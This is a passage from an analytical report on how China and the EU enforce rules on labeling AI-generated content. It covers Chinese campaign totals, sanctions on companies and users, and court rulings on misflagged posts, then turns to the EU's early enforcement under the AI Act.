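| 27 July 2026 | "Recently" | Not stated; 48,000 label corrections | 3,704 | Uncited news sources | – |
| 2 September 2026 | From July (AI campaign, phase two) | 5.61 million, plus 2,400 sites and apps | 49,000 | False information, violent or vulgar content, impersonation, harm to minors, fake engagement | 114 |

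### What the totals count

The CAC ran large campaigns before it had detailed labeling rules. In ten weeks of 2023 it closed 67,000 accounts, according to The Star's *China deletes 1.4 million social media posts* (2023), more than either phase of the 2026 AI campaign penalized. The 2023 campaign dealt with "self-media", which are accounts that individuals or small teams run outside news organizations.

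The first AI-focused campaign in the table began in April 2025. China Daily (2025) describes two phases, one against illegal AI applications and poor labeling, and the other against impersonation, rumors and pornography. The table has a total only for the first. Xinhua's *China has dealt with over 3,500 non-compliant AI products since April* (2025) combines missing labels with harmful face-swapping and voice cloning in one count, with no breakdown.

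The announcement of 12 February 2026, which covered 13,421 accounts, comes closest to a total for labeling alone. TechNode describes a campaign against AI content published without proper labels, and *China cracks down on unlabeled AI content on Weibo, Douyin*, by Li (2026), calls it the first major enforcement action disclosed since labels became mandatory. But the violations included fabricated stories, impersonation of public figures and invented incidents, and the CAC could have punished many of those posts as false information without the labeling rule. Li writes that platforms had to remove the accounts, while TechNode says only that the accounts faced penalties.

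On the same day, the CAC opened a month-long clean-up for the Lunar New Year. Its targets included mass-produced AI content and holiday travel rumors, but also posts that fuel "marriage fears" or flaunt wealth (Jiang, 2026, *Monthlong campaign launched to tackle AI misuse and misinformation*). Asia Business Daily's *98,000 Zimeiti Accounts Sanctioned En Masse* attributes the 708,000 removals to this campaign. The figure of nearly 40,000 accounts comes from the OECD's *AI Algorithms Used for Content Suppression and Low-Quality Content Cleanup in China* (2026), an AI-written summary, so that figure is less certain than the others.

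The CAC launched a second AI campaign on 30 April 2026, according to Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026). Its first phase had four targets, which the CAC named in the notice republished as Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026):

- large models that companies had not registered or filed;
- AI platforms with weak safety and review systems;
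- data poisoning, which means planting bad material in the data that AI systems draw on;
- failure to label synthetic content.

The notice gives one total for all four. It also counts 1,300 AI goods withdrawn from sale and nine open-source datasets taken down, which are not labeling cases in the ordinary sense.

The second phase moved further from labeling. The CAC's notice, in Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026), lists example cases in seven groups, none about missing labels. The groups include accounts that used AI to fake disaster scenes and rescue footage, grotesque remakes of classic novels, bots that imitate human commenters, and AI characters with pornographic profiles. The notice mentions labels only in describing how Doubao, Qwen and other AI services had tightened their compliance. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) gives the same totals in English.

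The short-video totals come from a separate effort that only partly concerns AI. Yicai Global (2026) reports that the CAC had penalized 68,000 accounts since January and in March told 12 major platforms to test and improve their labeling tools. The July notice, in Yicai's *短视频内容标注不规范 一批账号和平台被处置* (2026), names accounts that staged tear-jerking scenes without a fiction label, such as a delivery rider scratching a luxury car. The notice of 27 July, in Xinhua's *网信部门严管“自媒体”未规范标注信息来源行为* (2026), concerns current-affairs posts with missing or vague sources and does not mention AI.

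### The 98,000 accounts

The most widely repeated figure is also the most misreported. OECD's *China Removes 98,000 Accounts for Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*, another AI-written summary, has two errors in its title.

The figure comes from the CAC's notice of 3 May 2026, which is available in English in Deep News' *Cyberspace Authorities Tighten Oversight on Self-Media for Unlabeled Information Sources*. The notice is mainly about accounts that covered current affairs without citing sources. It also covers missing AI labels and missing fiction labels, and gives a single total for the accounts that platforms disciplined. MLex's *China cites AI labeling violations in crackdown on 'self-media' accounts* (2026) lists the same three violations.

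Only one of the notice's four groups of examples concerns AI. That group covers six of the 21 accounts, whose videos showed a golden retriever holding a child, a gorilla defending its young from a crocodile, and a Shiba Inu working as a chef. The CAC objected that such clips could mislead people unfamiliar with AI. The count of six in 21 suggests that unlabeled AI was a minority concern, but it can't be used to estimate the AI share because the CAC chose the examples.

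The 98,000 accounts in the notice were punished but not necessarily removed. Central News Agency's *China's Cyberspace Administration Punishes 98,000 Self-Media Accounts for Uncited Sources* (2026) reports that the CAC did not specify the punishments, which usually range from deleting videos to suspending the account.

Early coverage in China correctly emphasized the missing sources. *Chinese 'self-media' accounts penalized for misleading publishing* (Li, 2026), published in a state newspaper, leads with them. Yonhap, the South Korean news agency, cited the newspaper's coverage, and Asia Business Daily cited Yonhap. Asia Business Daily put the figure under a headline about an "All-Out War Against Illegal AI Content", beside a statement that many of the accounts had concealed their use of AI.

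### Which totals overlap

The September figures for the 2026 AI campaign must cover only the second phase, although the notice calls them cumulative. They include 5.61 million items, fewer than the 6 million announced for the first phase in July. Together, the two phases come to about 11.6 million items and 75,000 accounts, or somewhat fewer accounts if platforms penalized some of them twice.

The short-video totals probably overlap with other totals. The count announced on 10 July covers almost the same weeks as the first phase of the AI campaign, and an unlabeled AI video could fall under both. It is unclear from either notice whether such a video was counted twice. The count of 12 May goes back to January, so it also spans the February action and the New Year campaign. But its 520,000 videos cannot include all 543,000 items from the February action. The February figure presumably includes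 text and images, or posts from 2025.

The 2026 rows add up to about 319,000 penalized accounts. The real number could be much lower, but nobody outside the CAC can work out by how much.

### Items per account

The ratios in the last column of the table range from 8 to 259, which mostly reflects what each campaign targeted, not how prolific individual offenders were. They are low for the short-video drives, which dealt with individual creators, and high for the AI campaigns, which also dealt with apps and chatbots that produce content in bulk.

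Figures from a single platform show the same effect. According to Asia Business Daily, Douyin deleted 538,000 AI videos for copyright infringement and penalized more than 4,000 accounts in the first months of 2026. That is roughly 130 videos per account. For sexually explicit or vulgar AI content, Yicai Global's *WeChat Bans AI-Generated Posts as Human Content Creators Get Pushed Aside* reports 42,000 items from 14,000 accounts, or three per account.

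Some of the removed items may also come from accounts that were not penalized. If a platform deletes 100 posts by 50 people and suspends two of those people, the ratio is 50 removed items per penalized account, although the 50 people posted an average of two each.

Local and company figures suggest that the authorities do not count items consistently. The national total for the first phase of the 2025 campaign was 960,000, but China Daily, citing the CAC's own release, reports that platforms in Zhejiang province alone "intercepted and cleared" more than 25.5 million. If "intercepted" includes uploads that filters blocked before anyone saw them, that may explain the gap. TechNode's *Shanghai cracks down on illegal AI content on major platforms* (2025) reports that platforms in Shanghai had removed 820,000 posts about a week before the national announcement. That would be 85 percent of the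 national total, leaving very little for the rest of China. Toutiao, ByteDance's news app, reported removing 2.6 million low-quality AI items in 2025.

The growth in these totals is hard to interpret. Removals rose about sixfold and penalized accounts sevenfold from the first phase of the 2025 campaign to the first phase of the 2026 one. AI use grew over that period, so violations may well have grown too. But the 2026 campaign had a longer list of targets, and the CAC opened a dedicated channel for public complaints about AI. Both changes would have raised the totals even if violations had stayed level.

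### Labeled outputs and flagged posts

The CAC has also published compliance figures, in the February 2026 article by CAC bureau head Yu Yonghe (translated by Geopolitechs). Yu writes that in the first four months of the Labeling Measures, major generators such as Doubao and DeepSeek added labels to more than 150 billion outputs and supplied users with more than a billion labeled files. Platforms including Douyin and Weibo put prominent notices on more than 220 million posts. Yu calls these statistics preliminary. The figures count the companies' own actions, and no outside party has checked them.

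The 150 billion figure includes text, which makes it less striking than it looks. Xinhua's *China's AI content-labelling rules tame risks* (2026) reports that China had 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025. That is about 290 outputs per user over four months, or two to three a day, as one would expect if most were chatbot answers. Few of those would reach a social media platform. Still, the figure is decent evidence that the big providers attach labels on a huge scale, which fits the expectation that providers are the easiest part of the chain to regulate.

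These totals cannot be used to calculate the share of synthetic content that carries a label. Dividing the 220 million flagged posts by the 150 billion outputs gives 0.15 percent, and dividing them by the billion files gives 22 percent, but most outputs and files were never posted, and one file can be posted many times. The output and file totals also leave out anything made with smaller apps or with a model running on someone's own computer.

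Removals don't help either. The 543,000 items in the February announcement equal about 0.25 percent of the 220 million flagged posts, so it is tempting to conclude that only one post in 400 breaks the rule. The compliance rate that matters is coverage, which has a different denominator:

coverage = *L* / (*L* + *U*)

Here *L* is the number of labeled posts and *U* is the number that should have a label but do not. *L* is about 220 million if every notice was correct. *U* is unknown because the removal total includes only the unlabeled posts that somebody found. The CAC's figures are consistent with coverage of 99.8 percent if the 543,000 removed items were the only unlabeled posts, 50 percent if platforms missed as many posts as they labeled, and 20 percent if they missed four times as many.

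A later figure suggests that removals understate *U* considerably. Yicai reports that in the two months to 10 July, platforms removed 241,000 short videos for labeling violations and corrected or added labels 1.275 million times, so relabeling made up about 84 percent of these interventions. The count cannot replace *U* in the formula because it mixes AI labels with source and fiction labels. It does show that platforms mostly fixed labels instead of punishing people, which is a sensible way to treat careless posters. The CAC had also announced in May that it would make labeling a mandatory step in publishing a video, which should reach careless posters too.

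Finally, Yu cites a survey by the secretariat of the national cybersecurity standards committee. The committee also issued guidance on applying the labeling system. One month after the rules took effect, 76.4 percent of respondents had clearly noticed more labels on social media, news and video sites, and 60 percent thought the labels helped them identify AI content. Yu does not give the sample size or explain how the secretariat recruited respondents. Even so, an increase in labels is plausible, given the 220 million notices. The survey offers some evidence of how widely content is labeled, but very little about deception.

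### Whether false information has less room to spread

Yu also writes that the labeling system is "effectively narrowing the space for the spread of false information." This is the CAC's main claim about deception, but the article gives no measurements of false information before or after September 2025.

A test would need a count of AI rumors made in the same way over several years. Neither the police nor independent researchers appear to have published one. The nearest substitute is the monthly number of complaints about illegal and harmful content online. GMT8 Press' *In April of this year, a total of 16.861 million reports* (2026) reports a 6.3 percent decline from April 2025, which implies about 18 million complaints in that month, before the Labeling Measures took effect.

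The fall in complaints is consistent with Yu's claim, but the total also includes complaints about pornography, gambling and infringement. Suppose, using invented numbers, that complaints about AI rumors tripled from 200,000 in April 2025 to 600,000. The total would still have fallen by 6.3 percent if all other complaints fell by 9 percent. People also have to recognize a fake before they can report it as one, so the most convincing fakes are the least likely to be counted.

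Police cases show only that AI-generated rumors continue. OECD's *Chinese Police Crack Down on AI-Generated Misinformation Online* (2026) summarizes cases in Gansu and Henan, where people received warnings and administrative penalties for using AI to invent war reports and disaster news. In September 2026, a year after the Labeling Measures took effect, the CAC was still naming accounts that had faked disaster scenes. These cases do not refute Yu, because false information can become rarer without disappearing.

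Xinhua reports two findings from a team at Xi'an Jiaotong University that seem to support the claim. Users' skepticism toward unfamiliar content has risen by nearly 40 percent since the rules took effect, and in one cross-border investigation of AI-generated fake news, tracing the people responsible took 12 hours, compared with an average of 72. Greater skepticism would protect people from fakes, but it may also make them doubt real footage, and people may have become warier because AI videos are now common. The tracing result compares a single case with an average, but if tracing has become faster in general, the chance of punishment should have risen too.

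The same Xinhua article describes a trade in removing AI labels, which makes content harder to trace. Its reporters searched e-commerce and social media sites for phrases such as "AI mark removal" and found tools sold openly from 9.9 yuan (about $1.40) and custom services costing thousands of yuan. Sellers strip the metadata, convert the file several times and repost it across platforms. The hypothetical poster who earns an extra 200 yuan by leaving the label off one clip would make about twenty times the price of the cheapest tool.

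## China's sanctions on companies and users, and its court rulings

Campaign totals don't show what each person did, which law they broke or what penalty they received. Some of these details appear in the individual cases that Chinese regulators, police and courts publish. In these cases, companies are penalized mostly for missing labels, while users are penalized mostly for what their fakes claimed, under laws older than the labeling rules.

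### Companies that failed to label

On 25 November 2025, twelve weeks after the Labeling Measures took effect, the CAC announced that it had acted against a batch of mobile apps. It did not name the apps or say how many there were, but it described their violations, which *China TMT*, a newsletter from the law firm Bird & Bird, lists. Some apps that generate content had not labeled it explicitly, or had left the explicit label out of files that users exported. Some had left the implicit label out of the metadata, or had put it in the wrong place. Apps that distribute content had failed to check files for implicit labels, show viewers a notice, or give users a way to declare synthetic content.

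The regulators summoned the operators and set deadlines for corrections. They also removed apps from app stores or shut them down, according to MLex's *China moves against mobile apps over lapses in AI-content labeling rules* (2025). A small company can lose its whole business as a result.

On 28 April 2026 the CAC named three products from ByteDance, the company behind Douyin: Jianying, the Chinese version of the video editor CapCut; Maoxiang, where users create AI characters and interact with them; and Jimeng, which generates images and video. Recent inspections had found that they did not label AI content effectively, according to Jiang (2026), in *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps*. The CAC did not specify which marks were missing or how often.

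TechNode lists the legal bases as the Cybersecurity Law, the Interim Measures for generative AI services (the 2023 rules for chatbots and image generators) and the Labeling Measures. Local regulators summoned the operators, ordered corrections, issued warnings and punished the staff responsible.

The penalties on staff are the vaguest part. Jiang writes of "strict penalties on responsible personnel", while TechNode reports "stricter accountability", which might mean only internal discipline. Chen and Cash report for Reuters that the regulator gave no details.

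Two months earlier, CAC bureau head Yu Yonghe had cited Doubao, ByteDance's chatbot, as an example of a big generator that labels its output. A company can therefore add labels on a huge scale in one product and neglect them in others, so a large total of labeled outputs is a poor guide to whether the whole company complies.

The third set of company sanctions, announced on 10 July 2026, concerned short-video labels. The CAC's notice gave the full names of 18 accounts that had staged fiction without a label. The CAC closed the two accounts that had invented a disabled wife's pregnancy and a fundraising appeal for a sick child, and it muted or closed the other 16. It also told its local offices to summon some small and medium-sized platforms that had not enforced the labels properly, but it did not name the platforms, cite a law or mention a fine.

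### Whether anyone has paid a fine

The CAC has not published a fine in any of these labeling actions. The Labeling Measures set no fines and leave violations to be handled under other laws. But in the ByteDance case the CAC also cited the Cybersecurity Law, which does provide for fines. Regulators either chose not to impose one or did not disclose it.

Regulators normally seem to give services a chance to correct a problem before punishing them. In its notice of 2 September 2026 on AI services whose characters had pornographic profiles, the CAC reserved warnings, fines, removal and closure for services that refused to correct the problem, and again gave no amounts. The 2021 algorithm rules likewise impose no fine on platforms that correct the problem, unless the case is serious.

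This weakens deterrence. If a first violation brings a summons and an order to do what the law already required, a company can wait for an inspection before spending anything on labeling. ByteDance may have other reasons to comply, since it has to file new services with the same regulator and include material on its labeling. With that leverage, the regulator may not need fines, although outsiders can't observe how much it matters.

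The fines Chinese authorities have published in AI cases under competition law are also modest. Shanghai Qiaopin, a software company, supplied an AI system for automated phone calls to loan intermediaries, which used it for false advertising. The State Administration for Market Regulation, which polices advertising and competition, found that this broke Article 8(2) of the Anti-Unfair Competition Law, which bans helping others to advertise falsely. It ordered the company to stop and fined it 200,000 yuan (about $28,000), according to Digital Policy Alert's *State Administration for Market Regulation issued CNY 200’000 fine against Shanghai Qiaopin* (2026). The fine is twice the maximum under the 2021 algorithm rules.

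The other sum comes from a lawsuit between companies. Two firms ran AI writing tools that mass-produced fake product recommendations, and the operator of the social media platform where such posts appeared sued them. EHangzhou's *China's first AI-generated 'social recommendation post' case* (2026) identifies the court as the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court. It found unfair competition, ordered the firms to stop the service and awarded 100,000 yuan, according to OECD's *China's First AI-Generated Fake Review Case Ruled* (2026). (The OECD's title calls this a fine. It was damages.)

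In both cases the tool's supplier paid for its customers' deception. The labeling rules also apply to suppliers, but a supplier complies by adding marks, even if its customers then use the product to lie.

### Users punished for rumors and impersonation

In spring 2023, police in Gansu province detained a man surnamed Hong on suspicion of using ChatGPT to write a false story about a train crash that killed nine workers, which more than 20 accounts then published. The alleged offense was "picking quarrels and provoking trouble", a broad public-order offense that was in the Criminal Law long before anyone regulated synthetic media. Commentators nevertheless often call it the first case under the Deep Synthesis Provisions, which had come into force a few months earlier.

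The most recent list, which the cybersecurity arm of the Ministry of Public Security published on 24 November 2026, contains ten typical cases of people who used AI tools to make up rumors. Xinhua reproduced the list in full.

| What the person made | Motive, according to police | Sanction |
|---|---|---|
| Video of a glass bridge collapsing in Zhangjiajie while tourists run | Attention and followers | Criminal measures |
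| Video of a flooded night market in Guangzhou | Attention and followers | Criminal measures |
| Pictures and videos of the poster in police uniform, with police vehicles | Attention and followers | Criminal measures |
| Report that officials had seized smuggled rare earths worth 4.6 billion yuan | Attention and followers | Administrative penalty |
| Fake post in which a performer complains that a show was halted | Personal grievance | Administrative penalty |
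| Story that someone had swapped an exam candidate's answer papers | Attention and followers | Administrative penalty |
| Video of a production line for toxic artificial rice in Hubei | Attention and followers | Administrative penalty |
| Report of norovirus closing schools in four provinces | Attention and followers | Administrative penalty |
| Video, with a voice-over, claiming that a school's uniforms contained plastic (two people) | Attention and followers | Administrative penalty |
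| Livestream selling goods with a public figure's likeness | Sales and traffic | Administrative penalty |

None of the ten cases was based on a missing label. The police did not mention labels, so it is unclear whether any of the fakes had one.

The police quoted two laws instead. Article 29 of the Public Security Administration Punishments Law covers people who deliberately spread rumors or falsely report dangers, epidemics or disasters to disturb public order. It allows five to ten days' detention plus a fine of up to 1,000 yuan (about $140), or in minor cases up to five days or the fine alone. Article 291-1 of the Criminal Law allows sentences of up to seven years for false disaster reports. "Criminal measures" are steps such as detention or bail that police take before a trial, so the three most serious cases may still end in different ways. The police did not give the length of any detention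 or the amount of any fine.

The Guangzhou video closely resembles the flood clip described earlier. It shows water rushing through a real market, nearly as high as the power lines, though there was no flood. Here too, the threat of prison comes from the false disaster and not from the missing declaration, so the main risk in posting such a clip is the rumor law, and the labeling rule adds little.

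In nine of the ten cases, the police said the person wanted followers, traffic or sales, which suggests that these people posted for profit and should respond to penalties. But the police used nearly identical wording in eight of the cases, so it may be a stock phrase and not something investigators established each time. A fine of 1,000 yuan would be a weak deterrent by itself. It would deter someone who gains 200 yuan per clip only if the chance of getting caught were above 20 percent, so most of the deterrent must come from the threat of detention.

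The CAC's own cases against users are also mostly about deception. On 6 November 2026 it published examples from a drive against AI impersonation of public figures, which had led platforms to penalize nearly 4,000 accounts. Xinhua has the notice. It lists 14 accounts in four groups:

- seven cloned celebrities' faces or voices, or used pictures of their relatives, to sell goods;
- two used AI effects to spread false stories about public figures, for instance that one had Alzheimer's disease;
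- four posed as public figures and told stories in the first person to gain followers;
- one showed public figures in vulgar dances and intimate scenes.

The CAC did not mention missing labels in any of these cases. It wrote only that platforms had dealt with the accounts "according to law and agreement", the agreement being the contract users accept when they sign up. It did not disclose the penalties, and it replaced most of each account's name with asterisks, whereas the July notice on staged fiction had given full names.

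A year earlier, the CAC had announced a similar drive against AI impersonation in marketing, in which more than 11,000 accounts were punished (Jiang, 2025, *China moves against AI-generated misleading marketing content*). The impersonation continued after that drive. The smaller number in 2026 could mean there was less impersonation, or just that the second drive was shorter.

When Chinese authorities choose cases to warn the public, they rarely choose someone whose only fault was a missing label. Four of the CAC's 2026 notices, those of May, July, September and November, together present 76 accounts as examples. Only six, all from the May notice, are there for unlabeled AI content. Another 18, from the July notice, lacked a fiction label. The proportion is even smaller if the ten police cases are included. Because officials picked these examples, the proportion does not show how often platforms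 punish users over labels. In the February 2026 action, the penalties on 13,421 accounts were explicitly for publishing AI content without labels, among other things.

One likely reason is that the older laws carry penalties. Another is that labeling violations can be harder to prove. Police can disprove a false report of a bridge collapse by inspecting the bridge, but a labeling case requires evidence that the content is synthetic, which is harder to obtain if the poster denies it. Police also have little reason to pursue a missing label on a harmless clip. The cases provide little evidence that the duty to declare synthetic content deters people who intend to deceive.

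### A missing label as evidence of fault

A missing label has counted against a user in at least one civil case. A Beijing court decided the case in March 2026, and China Daily's *Court holds users liable for generated content online* (2026) reported it in July. The user had made AI videos about a livestreaming host who had died, which falsely claimed that the host had needed pills and alcohol to work, suffered from insomnia and anxiety, and had to stream 15 hours a day under pressure. The host's agency sued for damage to its own reputation.

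The court ruled for the agency and ordered the user to apologize and pay compensation (the report gives no amount). It held that AI users must check that the output is true before they publish it. It also found that the user had broken existing regulations by neither labeling the videos as AI-generated nor citing sources.

It is hard to know how much the missing label contributed. The falsehoods about the host would have been defamatory even with a label, and Wu Jiao, the presiding judge, said that users cannot use AI generation as an excuse to escape responsibility for the truth. This suggests that a label would not have protected the user. It might have reduced the harm, and perhaps the compensation, because fewer viewers would have believed the claims.

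The Chinese law article *AIGC标识义务的检视与定位* (*Review and Positioning of AIGC Labeling Obligations*) argues that the link between breaking the labeling duty and infringing someone's rights is hard to establish in law, and that courts should not stretch the duty too far in infringement disputes. If a missing label were enough to make someone liable, a person who forgot to tick a box could owe damages for a truthful video. But if courts ignored missing labels, the duty to declare would lose one of the few settings in which breaking it has consequences. The Beijing court took a middle position, treating the missing label as one element of fault alongside the failure to check facts.

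### Tang's text and the right to an explanation

People can also wrongly call real content synthetic. Xinhua's *China highlights AI-related content in crackdown on online rumors targeting businesses* (2026) reports that Chinese police published 14 cases of rumors about businesses in August 2026. In one case, a man in Yangzhou falsely claimed that a carmaker's video of a drifting maneuver was AI-generated, and also invented an accident in which a self-driving vehicle hit a sanitation worker. No labeling rule covers his claim about the video, because the video was a real recording.

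Platforms also misclassify content by accident, and a user named Tang sued one in the Beijing Internet Court, which specializes in online disputes. The court publicized the case in November 2026. The platform required creators to label AI-generated content. It classified a short written answer by Tang as containing unlabeled AI-generated content, hid it and muted the account for a day. Tang appealed to the platform without success, insisting that the text was original.

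The platform argued in court that its software had identified the text as AI-generated and that human reviewers had confirmed it (China Central Television, 2026). It refused to explain how, calling the method a technical secret.

A person who claims to have written something can normally produce drafts, but Tang's answer was short and written on the spot, so the court thought it unrealistic to expect them. Because the platform controlled both the detector and its results, the court required it to provide reasonable evidence or an explanation. The platform had provided neither, so the court found it in breach of contract and ordered it to restore the text and delete the record of the violation.

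The court accepted that a platform may check posts for AI content and punish users who do not label it, and it did not require the platform to publish its algorithm. Judge Gao Ya said that platforms should explain, in terms users can understand, how the detection works and what a user can do about a mistake, and that commercial secrecy alone is not a sufficient reason to refuse. The court did not have to determine whether Tang had written the text, because the platform could not justify the penalty. Since the claim was for breach of contract, the ruling governs a platform's dealings with its users and leaves open what happens when a regulator orders the removal. The reports don't give the date of the judgment, so the events may precede the Labeling Measures.

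Mistakes like this are likely to be common, even with a good detector. As an invented example, if a platform screens 100,000 texts, of which 5,000 are undeclared AI output, and its detector catches 80 percent of those and wrongly flags 2 percent of the human-written ones, it will flag 4,000 AI texts and 1,900 human ones. About a third of the flagged texts would then be human-written. Human review helps only if reviewers can tell the difference, and a paragraph of plain prose may contain no evidence of who or what wrote it.

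False accusations also weaken deterrence. In the example, a person who secretly uses AI has an 80 percent chance of punishment, while a person who writes unaided has a 2 percent chance. That gap is probably much narrower for short texts, and if both people were equally likely to be punished, the penalty would give neither a reason to change. Honest writers can also avoid false accusations by declaring their original work AI-generated, in which case more content would carry the label but the label would be less informative.

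The Labeling Measures offer little help to a person in Tang's position. They forbid anyone to harm others' lawful rights through improper labeling, according to a summary on the Chinese news site zgm.cn (2025). But *AIGC标识义务的检视与定位*, the Chinese law article mentioned above, lists missing rules on remedies among the Measures' defects, along with overlapping duties and inconsistent standards, and calls for a principle on how to handle wrong labels. For now, contract law offers a remedy, but users have to sue to get it, even over a one-day mute.

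Platforms can respond by keeping better evidence for each decision, which costs money, or by no longer punishing doubtful cases and instead attaching the milder notice that content is "suspected" of being synthetic. The second response would make punishment for undeclared AI text less likely, but it would also spare people like Tang a record of violations. The Tang ruling does not settle whether a wrong "suspected" notice would itself breach the contract.

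### More lawsuits over platform penalties

Tang's lawsuit is one of a rapidly growing number over platforms' penalties. The Beijing Internet Court accepted 311 such disputes in 2024, 2,970 in 2025 and 6,909 in the first ten months of 2026, according to China National Radio (2026). The count covers every kind of penalty that platforms impose on users and merchants, in online shopping, livestreaming and local services. Livestreaming alone accounts for 36.1 percent. The court has not published a separate figure for AI labels, so it is unclear how much of the increase involves AI detectors.

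Some of the growth also comes from agents who advertise to punished users and handle their appeals and lawsuits in bulk. Some of these agents forge evidence. In one case, a merchant's legal representative paid someone to issue 70 false electronic invoices as evidence that the merchant's prices were fair. The court rejected the claim and fined the representative.

The other rulings that China National Radio describes give a better idea of what the court expects. It upheld severe penalties where the platform had a clear record of violations:

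- One livestreamer kept claiming that probiotics and tea could treat autism or tinnitus, despite several warnings, and permanently lost the right to promote goods.
- Another told invented lurid stories with fans on air, drew more than 160 complaints in a month, and received an indefinite ban from streaming.
- A clothing seller repeatedly passed off recordings as live broadcasts and also lost streaming rights for good.

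But a platform that had frozen a merchant's money over two suspicious orders, and never checked whether they were fraudulent, had to release it. The court says platforms must be able to prove a violation, and should start with mild penalties and match them to the offense. Zhao Changxin, the court's vice-president, advised platforms to consult the public when they change their rules, give reasons for each penalty and make appeals easy.

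The court will let a platform permanently ban a persistent offender, but not on the basis of a score from a secret detector. A permanent ban is the heaviest penalty most profit-seeking posters could face from a platform. Proof is simple when a file still has its implicit label, but if someone has stripped the metadata, the platform has to defend its own judgment. Deception is most likely in these cases.

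### What typical cases can show

Most of the evidence here is what Chinese officials call typical cases. China IP Law Update's *Early Jurisprudence from Beijing on the Intersection of Artificial Intelligence* explains that courts publish these cases to educate the public and guide other judges, but that they are not binding precedents. The CAC says it publishes its own lists to strengthen "warning education".

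Typical cases are good evidence of what the authorities want to punish and which laws they use, but not of how often people get away with it. Xinhua reported that AI tools produced more than 2 billion audio and video clips in China in 2025, fourteen times as many as the year before, and ten police cases don't show the odds of punishment for any one of those. Nobody publishes a typical case in which the police detained someone for a video that turned out to be real, so the public learns of such errors only from lawsuits like Tang's. Outsiders also cannot check an example when the notice gives only a surname or two letters of an account name.

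Even so, publishing these cases may deter people, because deterrence depends on perceived risk. Far more potential imitators will see a post about someone facing prison for a fake bridge collapse than would otherwise hear of the arrest. If criminological research on publicized crackdowns applies, the effect would fade once frequent posters noticed that their own clips went unpunished.

### Political speech and the censorship criticism

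The same enforcement reaches speech that deceives nobody. In June 2026 the CAC announced penalties for accounts that had used AI to make false military content. One had invented a pregnant woman weeping over her husband's death on a military mission, and urged viewers to like and share the story. *China cracks down on AI-generated false military information* (Jiang, 2026) reports that the CAC also acted against accounts that had used AI to mock or distort the image of military-related public figures, and complained that the misconduct had damaged the military's image. Viewers usually recognize a caricature, and a label would not have answered the complaint about mockery, whereas in the EU an evidently satirical deepfake needs only a light disclosure.

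Several of the ten rumors on the police list concerned matters on which citizens have good reason to criticize officials and institutions, such as exam fraud, food safety and the quality of school uniforms. The police say these stories were false, and they may well be right. But the rumor provision covers any false claim that someone spreads deliberately to disturb public order, and the police make the first decision about what is false and what disturbs order. Someone who has a genuine complaint about uniforms and has made a video about it with an AI voice-over could reasonably decide not to post it.

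Critics of China's internet controls argue that labeling rules serve censorship as well as transparency. The rules give platforms one more ground for hiding a post. They also make it easier to find whoever made an unwelcome video, because the implicit label leads back to a provider that has verified its user's identity. A notice that real footage is "suspected" of being synthetic could discredit the footage without anyone having to delete it.

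The official reply, as zgm.cn reports it, is that generative AI had made it easy to spread false information, and that people had called for legislation, stronger technical supervision and more responsibility for platforms. When the Labeling Measures came out, a CAC official said they were meant to promote the healthy development of AI and protect the rights of citizens and the public interest. Xinhua, the state news agency, adds that labeling restores transparency without stifling innovation. None of this answers the point about tracing, and the CAC's explanation lists supervision and tracing among the purposes of the labels, along with informing viewers.

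The cases support part of the criticism. Chinese police and regulators could already punish unwelcome speech, and they used the older laws to do it in nearly every published case, so the labeling rules have added little to the penalties a speaker faces. The rules do make it possible to trace a file, but not if someone removes the metadata. Careful dissidents can remove it as easily as careful fraudsters, so tracing will tend to catch people who did not think they had anything to hide.

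The danger of false "suspected" notices is harder to assess because no published case involves one on political footage. In the closest case, the user, Tang, won against a company that had misapplied its own rules, but the lawsuit did not challenge any decision by the CAC.

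## The EU's enforcement record

No authority in the EU appears to have opened a case or issued a fine under Article 50 of the AI Act by early December 2026, four months after the labeling duties began. The European Commission has used its new powers under the Act on other matters, sending information requests about safety, security and copyright to more than 30 AI companies on 1 September. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, describes these requests as the first enforcement actions under the powers that took effect on 2 August.

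The EU therefore has no cases comparable to China's yet. Most of the available evidence is about preparation, though there is also a large public database that platforms fill under the Digital Services Act (DSA).

### What changed on 2 December

Older systems had a grace period for the first four months, so regulators could act only against new systems for missing marks. Since 2 December, they can also act against the image and video generators that people were already using in the summer.

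On the day the grace period ended, the EU also began to ban AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The highest fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, more than twice the maximum for missing marks (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Labels would do little for the victims, since a fake nude can humiliate the person in it even when everyone knows AI made it.

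Images, audio and video generated before 2 August remain exempt. Faegre Drinker points out that the final guidelines, unlike the draft, base this exemption on the date of generation. The maker of an unlabeled deepfake posted in November may therefore claim to have generated it in July. Provenance metadata can record when a file was generated, unless someone has removed it.

### Who enforces Article 50

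The European Commission and the member states share enforcement. The Commission's AI Office supervises systems whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model, according to the Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). It would therefore check whether ChatGPT marks its images. National market surveillance authorities supervise the rest, such as a small video app that runs on another company's model. They also supervise nearly all deployers, so acting against an unlabeled deepfake would fall to them.

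Member states had to appoint their authorities by 2 August 2025, and most were late. In March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points covered eight of the 27 countries, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks the Act, counted nine countries on 17 June that had designated both of the required types of authority. Another 12 had done part of the work, and six had appointed nobody. Both counts were made before the labeling duties began, and some countries have probably caught up since.

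The countries that have acted chose different arrangements. Romania gave the job to its telecoms regulator, ANCOM, which works with the broadcasting council on audiovisual content, according to *Frequently Asked Questions*, a page on an anonymous compliance site. Ireland, where many American technology companies have their European headquarters, divided the work among several regulators and named one as the contact point, according to Bird & Bird's *EU AI Act Update*.

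An authority can start an investigation itself or after a complaint, which anyone with grounds to suspect a violation may file. According to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes and cyber threats* (2026), an authority can order a company to correct, withdraw or recall a system, generally within 15 working days. For a company that sells a generator across Europe, withdrawal could cost more than a fine.

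Member states also have to set penalties in national law. Spain's government approved a draft law in March 2025 that would make failing to label AI-generated content a serious offense. The draft still needed parliament's approval at that point.

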